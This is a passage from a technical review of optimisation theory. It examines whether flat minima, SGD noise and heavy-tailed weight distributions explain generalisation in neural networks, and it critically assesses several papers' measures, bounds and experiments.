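Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, base an objection to the usual measures of sharpness on the rescaling that Fan and colleagues mention. Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

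f(x) = W₂ relu(W₁x),

and replace W₁ by cW₁ and W₂ by W₂/c. The output stays the same for every input, and so does the test error, but the Hessian changes. Let H₁₁ contain the second derivatives with respect to the first layer, H₂₂ those with respect to the second, and H₁₂ the mixed ones. Differentiating the loss twice shows that rescaling turns these blocks into

H₁₁/c², c²H₂₂ and H₁₂.

If H₁₁ and H₂₂ both have trace 50, the whole Hessian has trace 100 at c = 1 and about 5,000 at c = 10. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent minima whose largest Hessian eigenvalues are arbitrarily large.

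Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum by the size of the connected region around it in which the loss stays nearly constant. By this definition, every minimum with nonzero layers is infinitely flat, so volume does not help distinguish flat minima from sharp ones. Rescaling the layers maps a small box around the minimum to infinitely many other places without changing the loss in it, and these copies all lie in one connected region of nearly constant loss, which therefore has infinite volume.

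The objection proves that a sharp network can generalise well, but not that a flat network can generalise badly. Although rescaling can increase the trace without limit, it cannot reduce it below 2√(Tr H₁₁ · Tr H₂₂), so it cannot make every network flat. Training also constrains c, because gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared norms of the two layers and label noise tends to shrink that difference. Sharpness could therefore still correlate with test error among the networks that SGD reaches.

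### Scale-invariant sharpness

One reply is to perturb each weight in proportion to its size. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the largest rise in the training loss when each weight wⱼ changes by at most r|wⱼ|, for some small r. Rescaling a layer rescales the permitted changes by the same factor, so the measure stays the same.

In the two-weight network with output uv and target 1, changing each weight by at most a fraction r of its size can raise the product to at most (1 + r)²uv. Adaptive sharpness is therefore ½((1 + r)² − 1)² at every point on the curve uv = 1. When label noise moves SGD from (4, ¼) to (1, 1), the Hessian trace falls from about 16 to 2, but adaptive sharpness and the network's output do not change. Noise can therefore flatten a minimum without affecting test error.

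Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, point out that once a classification network gets every training label right, multiplying its outputs by a large constant still drives both the loss and adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing any predicted label. They therefore also use a version of adaptive sharpness that first divides the outputs by their standard deviation across classes.

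*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) combines an invariant measure of sharpness with the claim that SGD prefers flat minima. The measure, "Riemannian sharpness", is Tr(G⁻¹H), where G is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log p ∇log pᵀ over inputs and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. A change of coordinates that preserves the function transforms G and H in the same way, so its effects cancel.

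They model SGD as an SDE whose noise covariance is proportional to G. They assume that G is invertible and roughly constant near each minimum, that every minimum has zero training loss, and that barriers separate the minima. They conclude that the probability of a basin is proportional to √(det G/det H), which would favour low Riemannian sharpness.

The argument has several gaps:

- The basin probability they derive depends only on det H. As they acknowledge, G enters only when they rewrite the formula.
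- Their stationary density, exp(−bL/η), does not follow from the noise they assume. If G equals H, for example, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model gives the weights the same variance in every direction, whereas this density is wider in flat directions.
- G has no inverse in the case that Dinh and colleagues raise, because rescaling the layers changes no prediction.
- Their PAC-Bayes bound has Riemannian sharpness in the denominator. It falls as sharpness rises, which is the opposite of what they set out to prove.

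Experiments with two small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave more support to the assumption about the noise. The diagonals of the noise covariance and of the estimated Fisher matrix were almost parallel, with a cosine of at least 0.98. But when Ahmed and colleagues varied the batch size, Riemannian sharpness was always about 430 to 500 times the Hessian trace, so it added little information. As the batch size rose from 32 to 128 to 512 on CIFAR-10, Riemannian sharpness increased sixfold, while test accuracy went from 77.3% to 80.3% and then to 76.6%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low accuracy at batch size 32 to incomplete training.

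Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, instead measure the soft rank of the Hessian, which roughly counts the directions with appreciable curvature. This fits the calculation with S = h, where every direction contributes equally whatever its curvature. They show that, for large samples, the soft rank gives the expected gap between training and test loss if the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies and the network's errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its output.

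### Sharpness and test error across many networks

The best evidence for the second link comes from a 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues, which used many networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Wang and colleagues report that the study compared more than 40 measures and that those based on sharpness predicted test performance best. Later critics objected that its method could hide settings in which a measure fails.

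Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on newer networks and larger data sets. They checked whether sharpness had a high rank correlation with test error, or at least whether the flattest networks had low test error. A rank correlation of 1 means that the sharper of any two networks has the higher test error, and −1 means that it has the lower.

They found neither pattern in 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation was close to zero or negative. Among 72 versions of CLIP, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings, the sharper networks consistently did better on altered test images, such as sketches. For 50 copies of BERT fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, although error on one test set ranged from 45% to 95%.

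To check whether these failures came from large data sets or incomplete training, they trained 200 ResNet18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same image augmentations, sharper networks tended to have higher test error. Across all the ResNets, however, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of adaptive sharpness. For the transformers it was as low as −0.68.

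The learning rate explains part of this pattern. Networks trained with a higher learning rate ended up in flatter minima in both groups. When a ResNet is trained from scratch, a higher learning rate often improves test accuracy too, so flatness and accuracy rise together even if neither causes the other. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate can destroy useful features that CLIP learned from a much larger data set. The flatter networks then do worse on altered images.

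The appropriate sharpness measure also depends on the data. In a diagonal linear network, one form of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients |βⱼ|, and another equals the largest of them. The sum predicts test error well when few true coefficients are nonzero, while the maximum suits problems in which many coefficients matter. On a sparse problem, the rank correlation between the sum and test error was about 0.8, so even the appropriate measure was an imperfect predictor.

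Newer work has not settled the question. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure of sharpness and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) finds that both sharp and flat networks can generalise perfectly in synthetic tasks, and relates the difference in sharpness to the shape of the boundary between classes.

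### Training for flatness directly

Deliberately changing flatness can test whether it causes good generalisation, which a correlation cannot show. The standard method is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), from *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). At each step, SAM moves a distance r uphill along the gradient, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. SAM improved test results on a range of tasks, but this supports a causal role for flatness only if SAM helps solely by lowering sharpness.

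In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) examined this on a task where each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They set d = 30, trained networks with one hidden ReLU layer on 100 examples using SAM with b = 1, and measured sharpness by the Hessian trace.

| Network | Do all the flattest perfect fits generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
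|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, under a condition on the training set | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias term is a constant added to a unit's input. It lets a unit respond to a single training example and to nothing else, so a network with 100 such units can memorise the training set. Suppose one unit is active on an example, with activation z and outgoing weight a. A perfect fit requires az = ±1. The squared gradient of the output is then

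z² + a²(d + 1) ≥ 2√(d + 1),

which is at least 11.1 for d = 30. With loss ½(f − y)², the Hessian trace at a perfect fit is the average of this quantity over the training examples. It does not depend on how many other inputs activate the unit. A memorising network with 100 units and a network with four units that computes the rule can therefore both reach the minimum of 11.1. The first gets almost every new input wrong, and the second gets all of them right.

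Without bias terms, a unit that is active on x is inactive on −x, so it generally responds to half of all inputs and cannot single out one example. For such networks, Wen and colleagues prove that the flattest fits generalise once n is somewhat larger than d. In the network with bias terms, SAM found a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse. With layer normalisation, SAM generalised almost perfectly even though some of the flattest fits only memorise, so something other than low sharpness must have led it to a solution that generalises.

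Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested the link between flatness and generalisation on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and learns the general rule only much later. Harwani trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 or 113, with five random seeds per setting. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) alone led them to flatter minima, but they still only memorised the data. Weight decay alone was enough for them to learn the rule, and adding SAM cut the number of epochs this took by up to a factor of four. Each SAM step computes two gradients, so adding SAM reduced computation by at most about a factor of two.

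Harwani explains this using Wen and colleagues' task. For one choice of weights with d = 30 and n = 100, a memorising network and a network that computes the rule both have a Hessian trace of 32. The squared length of the weight vector is 87,200 for the first and 16 for the second, so weight decay can distinguish the two networks even though they are equally flat by this measure. SAM speeds up the change from memorising to generalising because some memorising solutions that are stable under gradient descent are unstable under SAM. Harwani also finds sharp networks that generalise, which contradicts a 2025 claim by Han and colleagues that grokking requires flatness.

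Noise can also improve test error without leading to a flatter minimum. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a loss with two weights in which a minimum that generalises poorly is deeper and broader than one that generalises better. SGD settled in the better minimum, where the gradients of different examples varied less, and had a lower average test loss than gradient descent with or without added Gaussian noise. This agrees with the argument of Xu and colleagues that SGD tends to reach minima with weak gradient noise.

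### Full-batch training

If good generalisation required random batches, training on the full data set at every step should generalise worse, however carefully it is tuned. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, computing each gradient over all 50,000 images, and added changes to the training method one after another. All runs in the table used random shifts and flips of the images.

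| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, b = 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of passes | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also clipping the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

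Longer training and clipping reduced the gap between full-batch training and SGD from 20.3 to 1.9 percentage points. Most of the gap therefore came from too few steps and unstable training. Clipping here limits the length of a full-gradient step, so it does not protect against rare, extreme batches.

The penalty is η/4 times the average squared length of the gradient over fixed blocks of images. It is SGD's deterministic term in the finite-step analysis, and it includes the variance of the block gradients. So the experiment shows that random steps are unnecessary on CIFAR-10, but not that training can do without every effect of noise. The last changes raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, but they removed about 30% of the remaining errors. Adding the same penalty to SGD made no significant difference.

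Random alterations of the images are another source of noise, so Geiping and colleagues also trained without them. Full-batch training then reached 89.2%, while SGD reached 84.3% at its usual settings and 90.1% after retuning. With ten altered copies of each image, chosen once before training, the two methods were almost equal, at 95.1% and 95.2%. Full-batch training also matched or beat SGD on two larger ResNets and a DenseNet, and came within about half a percentage point of it on VGG16.

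Flatness may still have helped generalisation. In plots of the loss along a random direction, the plain full-batch solution was visibly sharper than SGD's, and training with clipping and the penalty gave a flatter one. The experiment removed the noise without holding flatness fixed, so it tests only whether noise is necessary.

A training method that matches small-batch SGD on CIFAR-10 may not match it on harder tasks. *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* (2022) trained VGG16 with large batches and rescaled every gradient to the same length. This reached 89.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.6% for small-batch SGD. On CIFAR-100 it reached 58.1%, compared with 55.9% for ordinary large-batch training and 64.3% for small batches. Rescaling the large-batch gradients to the length of small-batch gradients raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 63.5%, but this method still needs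 information from small batches.

Adjusting the number of updates closed the gap in some of the experiments mentioned in the first section, but Geiping and colleagues cite a study in which a significant gap remained after a systematic search for the best learning rate. Whether full-batch training can match SGD on large data sets is still open, partly because testing it takes so much computation.

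### Training on each example once

Language models often see most of their pretraining text only once, so each batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test loss. Flatness is supposed to guard against the shift between training and test loss, but that shift disappears when there is no fixed training set to overfit. Noise could still matter by leading SGD to a region of weight space with a lower test loss.

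Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, looked for such an effect with GPT-2-small on the text collection C4, and with ResNet18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images similar to CIFAR-10. They also trained a newer convolutional network on ImageNet, using ten passes over randomly altered images to imitate a single pass. With many passes over the same data, small batches eventually reached a better test loss, as Keskar and colleagues would expect. In a single pass, larger batches were better at every number of steps.

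Comparing batch sizes at an equal number of steps isolates the effect of noise, but it gives the larger batch more data, so it doesn't show that large batches need less computation. For a fixed number of examples, small batches allow more steps, and Vyas and colleagues conclude that this saving in computation is the only advantage of small batches in a single pass through the data.

Vyas and colleagues also tested whether noise had led SGD to a different kind of solution. They increased the batch size partway through a run. The loss quickly dropped and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, in some cases shifted in time. Networks trained with different amounts of noise also gave similar outputs once the noise was equal. This suggests that SGD roughly follows the path of gradient descent, which they call the "golden path", with fluctuations around it.

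They prove a version of this for a quadratic loss with constant isotropic noise. In that case the average weights follow gradient descent exactly, and more noise can only raise the expected loss. The losses of real networks are not quadratic, so the support for the general claim comes from the experiments.

Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay, a form of regularisation, sometimes improved the test loss even in a single pass, where every example is new and there is no training set to overfit. Noise could therefore have helped too. It could matter again when a language model is fine-tuned for many passes over a small data set, which is closer to the image experiments.

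### An experiment that would separate the two links

Separating the links requires varying noise and flatness independently. One could train the same network with small batches and with the full data set, adjusting the strength of an added penalty during training to hold a scale-invariant measure of sharpness at a chosen value. Each batch size would need runs at several sharpness values, with the same starting points, number of steps, final training loss and size of weights. CIFAR-100 would be a better test than CIFAR-10, because the generalisation gap from large-batch training is harder to close there.

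An experiment should use at least two different penalties to reach each level of sharpness, since a method such as SAM can affect generalisation other than through sharpness. If the penalties lead to different test errors at equal sharpness, the sharpness measure leaves out something important.

If test error depends on sharpness but not on batch size at a fixed sharpness, flatness explains the benefit of noise. If small batches still do better at equal sharpness, noise must also help in another way, perhaps by favouring weights at which the gradients of different examples agree. If changing the sharpness at a fixed batch size does not affect test error, flatness does not improve generalisation for that network and data set, even if noise reliably leads SGD to flat minima.

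## Do heavy tails in the weights predict generalisation?

Heavy tails can appear in the weights even when the gradient noise has light tails. Near a minimum, SGD multiplies the distance from it by a random factor at every step, and after many steps that distance can have infinite variance. Several papers propose that networks with heavy-tailed weights generalise better. Heavy tails and better generalisation often occur together in image-recognition networks, but the learning rate and batch size influence both, and none of the proposed bounds shows that heavy tails cause the better generalisation.

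### How light-tailed data produce heavy-tailed weights

Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, analyse linear regression in which every step uses new examples. The simplest case has one weight w, standard normal inputs x, Gaussian targets y and the loss ½(wx − y)². Let S be the batch mean of x², and Q the batch mean of xy. An SGD step is then

wₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηS) wₖ + ηQ.

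At any fixed weight, all moments of the gradient noise are finite. The random factor 1 − ηS is the multiplicative noise, and ηQ is the additive noise.

A simpler factor shows how multiplication creates a power law. Suppose the factor is 2 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise. The weight grows to 2^k times its usual size only after k doublings in a row, which has probability 8^(−k) = (2^k)^(−3). The chance that the weight exceeds a large value t therefore falls like t^(−3).

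For a general factor M, suppose the chance that |w| exceeds a large t is Ct^(−α). After multiplication by M, this chance becomes Ct^(−α) E|M|^α. The additive noise hardly matters that far out, so the distribution can stay the same only if E|M|^α = 1. For the regression, this gives

E|1 − ηS|^α = 1.

Here α is the exponent of the power law and can exceed 2. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less. The mean of S is 1 and the mean of S² is 1 + 2/b, so α = 2 gives 1 − 2η + η²(1 + 2/b) = 1, and the variance becomes infinite at

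η = 2/(1 + 2/b).

Solving the equation for other values of α gives the learning rates at which other moments become infinite.

| Moment of the weight that becomes infinite | α | Learning rate, b = 1 | Learning rate, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth moment | 4 | 0.38 | 1.33 |
| Variance | 2 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Mean absolute value | 1 | 1.05 | 1.95 |

As the batch size grows, all three thresholds approach 2, the stability limit of gradient descent at curvature 1. With b = 1, the weight settles into a stationary distribution at learning rates up to about 2.42, where the average of log|1 − ηS| reaches zero. At η = 2.2, therefore, single-example SGD can reach a stationary distribution even though gradient descent diverges, but that distribution has no mean. These moments are finite after any finite number of steps and become infinite only in the long-run limit.

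With a finite data set, gradient noise at fixed weights has finite variance, but the weights can still be heavy-tailed. In the earlier case of two examples with curvatures 0.9 and 2.5, SGD with η = 1 multiplies the displacement by 0.1 or −1.5. If the two examples have their minima at different points, the tail equation gives α ≈ 1.7. If they share a minimum, there is no additive noise, and the weight converges to that minimum. The weight stays bounded if no batch has a curvature above 2/η, because the factor then never exceeds 1 in size.

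In *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, Hodgkinson and Mahoney extend the result beyond linear regression, including to non-convex losses. They prove that the tail of the weights lies between two power laws if the updates shrink distances on average but expand them with positive probability far from the minimum. A real network may not meet the second condition, because its loss is approximately quadratic only near a minimum.

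### Heavy-tailed weights without Lévy noise

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues argue that a Lévy equation describes SGD better than a Brownian one when α is below 2. This is true of a Brownian equation with constant noise, which gives Gaussian weights in a quadratic valley. But the order-1 SDE with weight-dependent noise also has a power-law stationary distribution. For the one-weight regression, solving the Fokker–Planck equation gives

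α = 1 + b/η.

At b = 1 and η = 2/3, the Brownian equation gives a tail exponent of 2.5, while the exact value is 2. At b = 10 and η = 5/3, it gives 7, and the exact value is again 2. The equation produces the power law but leaves out overshooting, which matters more as the batch grows. Since a Brownian equation can produce heavy tails, heavy-tailed weights are not evidence for a Lévy equation.

The large excursions also differ from Lévy jumps in that they build up over several consecutive expanding steps, often with the weight swinging from one side of the minimum to the other. Hodgkinson and Mahoney simulated a one-weight loss with many basins, using only Gaussian noise. With strong multiplicative noise, the weight moved easily between basins but still spent much of its time close to minima. They saw signs that exit times depended more on a basin's width than its height, as in the Lévy view,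 but did not prove this.

### Tail index, learning rate and batch size

With p weights and independent standard normal inputs, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues prove that the variance becomes infinite at

η = 2b/(p + b + 1).

If the batch size is much smaller than the number of weights, this is approximately a threshold on η/b. They also prove that tails become heavier as the learning rate rises or the batch size falls, as long as α is at least 1.

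They tested this in a regression with 100 weights, learning rates η from 0.02 to 0.2 and batch sizes b from 1 to 20. For each setting they ran SGD from 1,600 starting points and averaged the last 500 steps of each run. By a generalised central limit theorem, these averages approach a stable distribution when α is below 2. The estimated α fell as η/b rose, and it was below 1 in some settings. With RMSprop in place of SGD, most estimates were around 2.

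Running thousands of copies of a neural network would have taken too much computation, so the paper pools the weights within each layer and treats them as independent draws from one stable distribution. In three-layer fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimated tail index fell as the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/b) rose. In an 11-layer VGG network, it also fell in layers 2 to 8, but layers 1, 9 and 10 looked Gaussian.

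The pooled estimates use the same formula as the disputed measurements of gradient noise, so unequal weight sizes within a layer could lower them too. The regression experiment avoids this problem because it compares separate runs. So the evidence that multiplicative noise produces heavy tails is strong for linear regression but much weaker for neural networks.

### The fractal dimension of the training path

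The first proposed link to generalisation uses the geometry of the path the weights follow. *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues, 2020) bounds the largest gap between training and test loss anywhere on this path. The bound depends on the path's Hausdorff dimension, a measure of roughness that can take fractional values.

For stable Lévy motion in two or more dimensions, this dimension equals α. Over a time t the motion typically covers a distance of t^(1/α), so it takes a time of about r^α to leave a ball of radius r. Covering the path for one unit of time therefore takes about r^(−α) balls. If the loss changes little within each ball, it is enough to control the gap at one point per ball, and the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of balls, which is proportional to α. For a loss between 0 and 1, the result is

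gap ≤ √( (2D log(nK²) + log(1/q)) / n ),

with probability at least 1 − q. Here D is an upper limit on the dimension for every possible training set, and K limits how fast the loss changes with the weights.

The number of weights does not appear in the bound, and the bound's values are small. With n = 50,000, K = 1 and q = 0.05, it is 0.030 for D = 2 and 0.022 for D = 1. Raising K to a million increases the value for D = 2 to only 0.056.

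These values are smaller than the generalisation gaps of many real networks. For example, the small-batch CIFAR-10 networks of Keskar and colleagues had gaps of more than 8 percentage points between training and test accuracy. Accuracy is not a smooth loss, but a smoothed version would show a similar gap. The theorem applies only above some unspecified number of examples, and it assumes that the set of possible data points is countable and that the path meets a regularity condition. Such networks must fail at least one of these requirements, so the small values do not guarantee a small gap.

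A second theorem by Şimşekli and colleagues uses the dimension of the path for the actual training set. It adds a term for how strongly the path depends on the data, and they acknowledge that the underlying condition is hard to verify. After publication, they corrected a mistake in the theorem's statement and proof. Lim and colleagues prove a similar bound for gradient descent with chaotic perturbations, which includes √(α/n) and a term for the information the path contains about the data. They note that a smaller α can increase the training loss, so the smallest α is not necessarily the best.

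A more basic problem is that the dimension depends on small movements, while heavy tails describe large ones. Removing every jump longer than 1 from a stable Lévy motion makes all its moments finite but leaves its dimension at α. If a little Brownian motion is added instead, the large jumps remain, but the dimension rises to 2. Stable noise links the two properties because a single α controls jumps of every size. A run of SGD has finitely many steps, so its set of weights has dimension 0, or 1 if straight lines join the points. The bound therefore concerns the continuous-time model rather than SGD itself.

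Şimşekli and colleagues trained VGG networks with 4 to 19 layers on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate and batch size. They estimated α in each layer from the last pass through the data and used the largest value as an upper limit on the dimension. Networks with a higher value had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, whereas the number of weights did not predict the gap. But differences in depth, learning rate or batch size could affect both the estimate and the gap.

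### Compressing heavy-tailed weights

When a vector has many independent, heavy-tailed entries, a few of them account for most of its norm. *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues, 2021) uses this to link heavy tails to pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. A network that changes little when most of its weights are pruned effectively has few parameters, which should limit overfitting.

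Suppose pruning keeps the largest 10% of the weights. With Gaussian weights, the vector of removed weights is about 75% as long as the full weight vector, regardless of network size. With power-law weights of α = 1.5, the ratio is typically about 17% for 10,000 weights and 8% for a million. Barsbey and colleagues prove that for α below 2, this ratio goes to zero as the network grows, for any fixed share of removed weights. They prove similar results for removing whole units and for simplifying the weight matrices.

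The theorems assume that, as the network grows and training continues, the weights in each layer become independent draws from one heavy-tailed distribution. Barsbey and colleagues do not prove that SGD produces such weights, leaving that to future work. The theorems also hold under weaker forms of independence, but they need the heavy tails. The closest existing result for SGD covers networks with one hidden layer, and its limit has finite variance.

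Their generalisation bound concerns the test error of the pruned network. It adds to the original network's training error, counted with a safety margin, a term of at least

√( (κ + ε) p log n / n ),

where κ is the share of weights that remain and ε is a small correction that depends on κ and n. Their smaller fully connected network for MNIST has about 14 million weights and 60,000 training examples. If 10% of the weights remain, this term is about 21, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. It falls below 1 only if pruning leaves about one weight in 10,000, and the full bound multiplies it by a further constant above 1. The bound is therefore uninformative at the sizes in the experiments, except under extreme pruning.

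Barsbey and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they reached 100% training accuracy. Networks with a higher η/b had lower estimates of α and kept more of their accuracy after pruning, although pruning whole units from the fully connected networks worked poorly. The networks with the highest α consistently had the lowest test accuracy, but accuracy did not always improve as α fell further.

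The tails in these networks may also be too light for the theorem to explain the pruning results. In one convolutional layer, α was about 1.95. For independent weights with that index, the squared pruning error eventually shrinks in proportion to p^(1 − 2/α), where p is the number of weights, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 10³⁹ times as many weights. The pruning results could instead reflect unequal weight sizes within a layer, which also lower the pooled estimate of α. The networks of each type differed mainly in learning rate and batch size, so the experiments do not show that heavier tails would improve test accuracy if those settings were fixed.

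### Sensitivity to a single training example

Another approach is to measure how much the trained weights depend on any one training example. A training algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one example changes its expected loss on any input by at most ε. The expected gap between training and test loss is then also at most ε. *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (Raj, Barsbey and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to a linear regression whose weights follow a Lévy equation.

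For α below 2, the expected squared loss is infinite, so the algorithm is not stable under that loss. Raj and colleagues therefore measure stability with |error|^p, where p is below α. They find that heavier tails improve stability until α falls to a threshold that depends on the variance of the data. Below that threshold, heavier tails may not improve stability. Lower bounds with the same dependence on α confirm that this dependence is not an artefact of the proof.

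A case with one weight shows where the threshold comes from. Let s be the mean squared input, and let the weight follow

dw = −sw dt + dL^α.

In the stationary distribution, the average of |w| is

(2/π) Γ(1 − 1/α) (αs)^(−1/α),

where Γ is the gamma function. Replacing one example changes s slightly, and the effect on this average is proportional to the average divided by αs. As α falls, the gamma function grows because extreme values become more common, while the last factor shrinks if s is large. At s = 1,000, lowering α from 2 to 1.3 reduces the sensitivity by 38%, but below that it rises again and goes to infinity at α = 1. At s = 1, heavier tails always make it worse.

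Whether heavy tails help depends on what stays fixed as α changes. The comparison above keeps the noise coefficient at 1, but in the Lévy equation for SGD the coefficient is η^((α−1)/α)σ. If the scale σ of the gradient noise stays fixed instead, ηs replaces s in the comparison. Heavier tails then help only if ηs is above about 72, but gradient descent on this loss diverges when ηs exceeds 2. So with σ fixed, heavier-tailed gradient noise makes SGD less stable in this one-weight model at every practical learning rate.

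Raj, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed SGD with General Loss Functions*, extend the approach to non-convex losses. They assume that the loss pulls the weights back from far away and that its second and third derivatives are bounded. Their bound falls as 1/n and again depends non-monotonically on α. With enough weights, the bound decreases as the tails become heavier, until α falls to a threshold.

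Some constants in this bound have no stated values, but the bound depends on α only through an upper limit on the average distance of the weights from the origin. One can compare this limit with the exact average distance for a quadratic bowl of curvature 1 with a million weights.

| Tail index α | Main term of the upper limit | Exact average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 4 × 10⁹ | about 1,000 |
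| 1.5 | about 9 × 10⁷ | about 1,600 |

The limit falls by a factor of about 45 as the tails get heavier, while the actual distance increases, so the predicted benefit of heavy tails here comes from how loose the limit is. The limit is also far larger than the number of training examples, n, in ordinary image data sets, so dividing it by n would not bring the bound below 1 unless the other constants were tiny.

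### Bounds from the fractional Fokker–Planck equation

Dupuis and Şimşekli (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Heavy-Tailed SDEs through the Fractional Fokker-Planck Equation*, follow the whole probability distribution of the weights during training. For a Lévy equation with noise coefficient c and jumps equally likely in all directions, the counterpart of the Fokker–Planck equation is

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇L) − c^α (−Δ)^(α/2) ρ.

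The last term makes the density ρ spread by jumps when α < 2 and by ordinary diffusion when α = 2. It damps each wave-like variation in ρ at a rate proportional to the variation's frequency raised to the power α.

Dupuis and Şimşekli prove bounds on the generalisation error that hold with high probability, by estimating how entropy changes under this equation. Earlier bounds either held only on average or contained measures of dependence between the weights and the data that nobody could compute. The new bounds avoid both problems and depend less strongly on the number of weights. They are still proved for the Lévy equation, so they apply to SGD only if that equation models SGD well.

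Dupuis and Şimşekli also find a phase transition, where heavier tails can improve or worsen the bound depending on the structure of the problem. This result agrees with the stability results and contradicts the conclusion from the fractal-dimension bound that heavier tails always help.

### Tests of fractal-dimension measures

A measure can predict generalisation even if the bound behind it is loose. Later work estimates a path's dimension without assuming stable noise. It uses persistent homology, which tracks how points join into clusters as the linking distance grows. The simplest version connects N points from the path with the shortest possible tree. If the path has dimension D above 1, the tree's length grows like N^(1 − 1/D), so the growth rate gives an estimate of D.

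Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, tested measures of fractal dimension and found that variation in the training settings confounded their correlation with the generalisation gap. If a higher learning rate changes the dimension and reduces the gap, the dimension and the gap are correlated across runs with different learning rates, even if the dimension has no effect on the gap. The same problem affects the experiments of Şimşekli and colleagues and of Barsbey and colleagues.

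Tan and colleagues also found that the dimension fails to predict the gap for networks trained from poor starting points. We can't tell from a path's roughness which region of weight space it passes through, and that region can matter a great deal, as in the experiment of Liu and colleagues. Tan and colleagues also found that the measures fell, rose and fell again as network size increased, a pattern called double descent.

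*Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* (2020) also uses fractal dimension, but to compare the complexity of the boundary between a trained classifier's predicted classes with that of the data. The method was not competitive with the best entries in a contest on predicting generalisation, and its results varied widely.

Florindo and Misturini (2026), in *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks*, return to the tail index, α. They take the logarithm of the ratio between each weight's values in successive passes through the data and fit a stable distribution to these changes. For a stable distribution with characteristic function φ, plotting log(−log|φ(u)|²) against log u gives a straight line with slope α, which they use to predict generalisation.

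They compare it with other measures using each measure's Kendall rank correlation with the generalisation gap. The table includes the strongest of the other measures, three of which are based on PAC-Bayes bounds.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier dimension | 0.680 | 0.672 | 0.551 |
| PAC-Bayes, flatness | 0.613 | 0.545 | 0.546 |
| PAC-Bayes, distance from the origin | 0.369 | 0.676 | 0.516 |
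| PAC-Bayes, distance from the starting weights | 0.429 | 0.619 | 0.516 |
| Inverse margin | 0.473 | 0.657 | 0.386 |

A correlation of 0.680 means that the measure orders about 84% of pairs of networks correctly. Florindo and Misturini claim the highest correlation on all three data sets, but on SVHN one of the PAC-Bayes measures is slightly ahead, and on MNIST the lead is only 0.005. Most of their SVHN coefficients are multiples of 1/105, which suggests they used about 15 networks, since 15 networks form 105 pairs. With so few networks, the correlation between two unrelated measures would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, so differences of a few thousandths are too small to rank the measures.

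The fitted index may also reflect something other than heavy-tailed noise. If a weight and its change are independent Gaussian variables centred on zero, their ratio follows the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, because some weights are close to zero. Taking the logarithm shrinks the largest values, but for small relative changes the logarithm is close to the ratio, so a stable fit can still give a low α. The comparison reports only overall correlations, without holding the training settings fixed, so it does not answer Tan and colleagues' objection.
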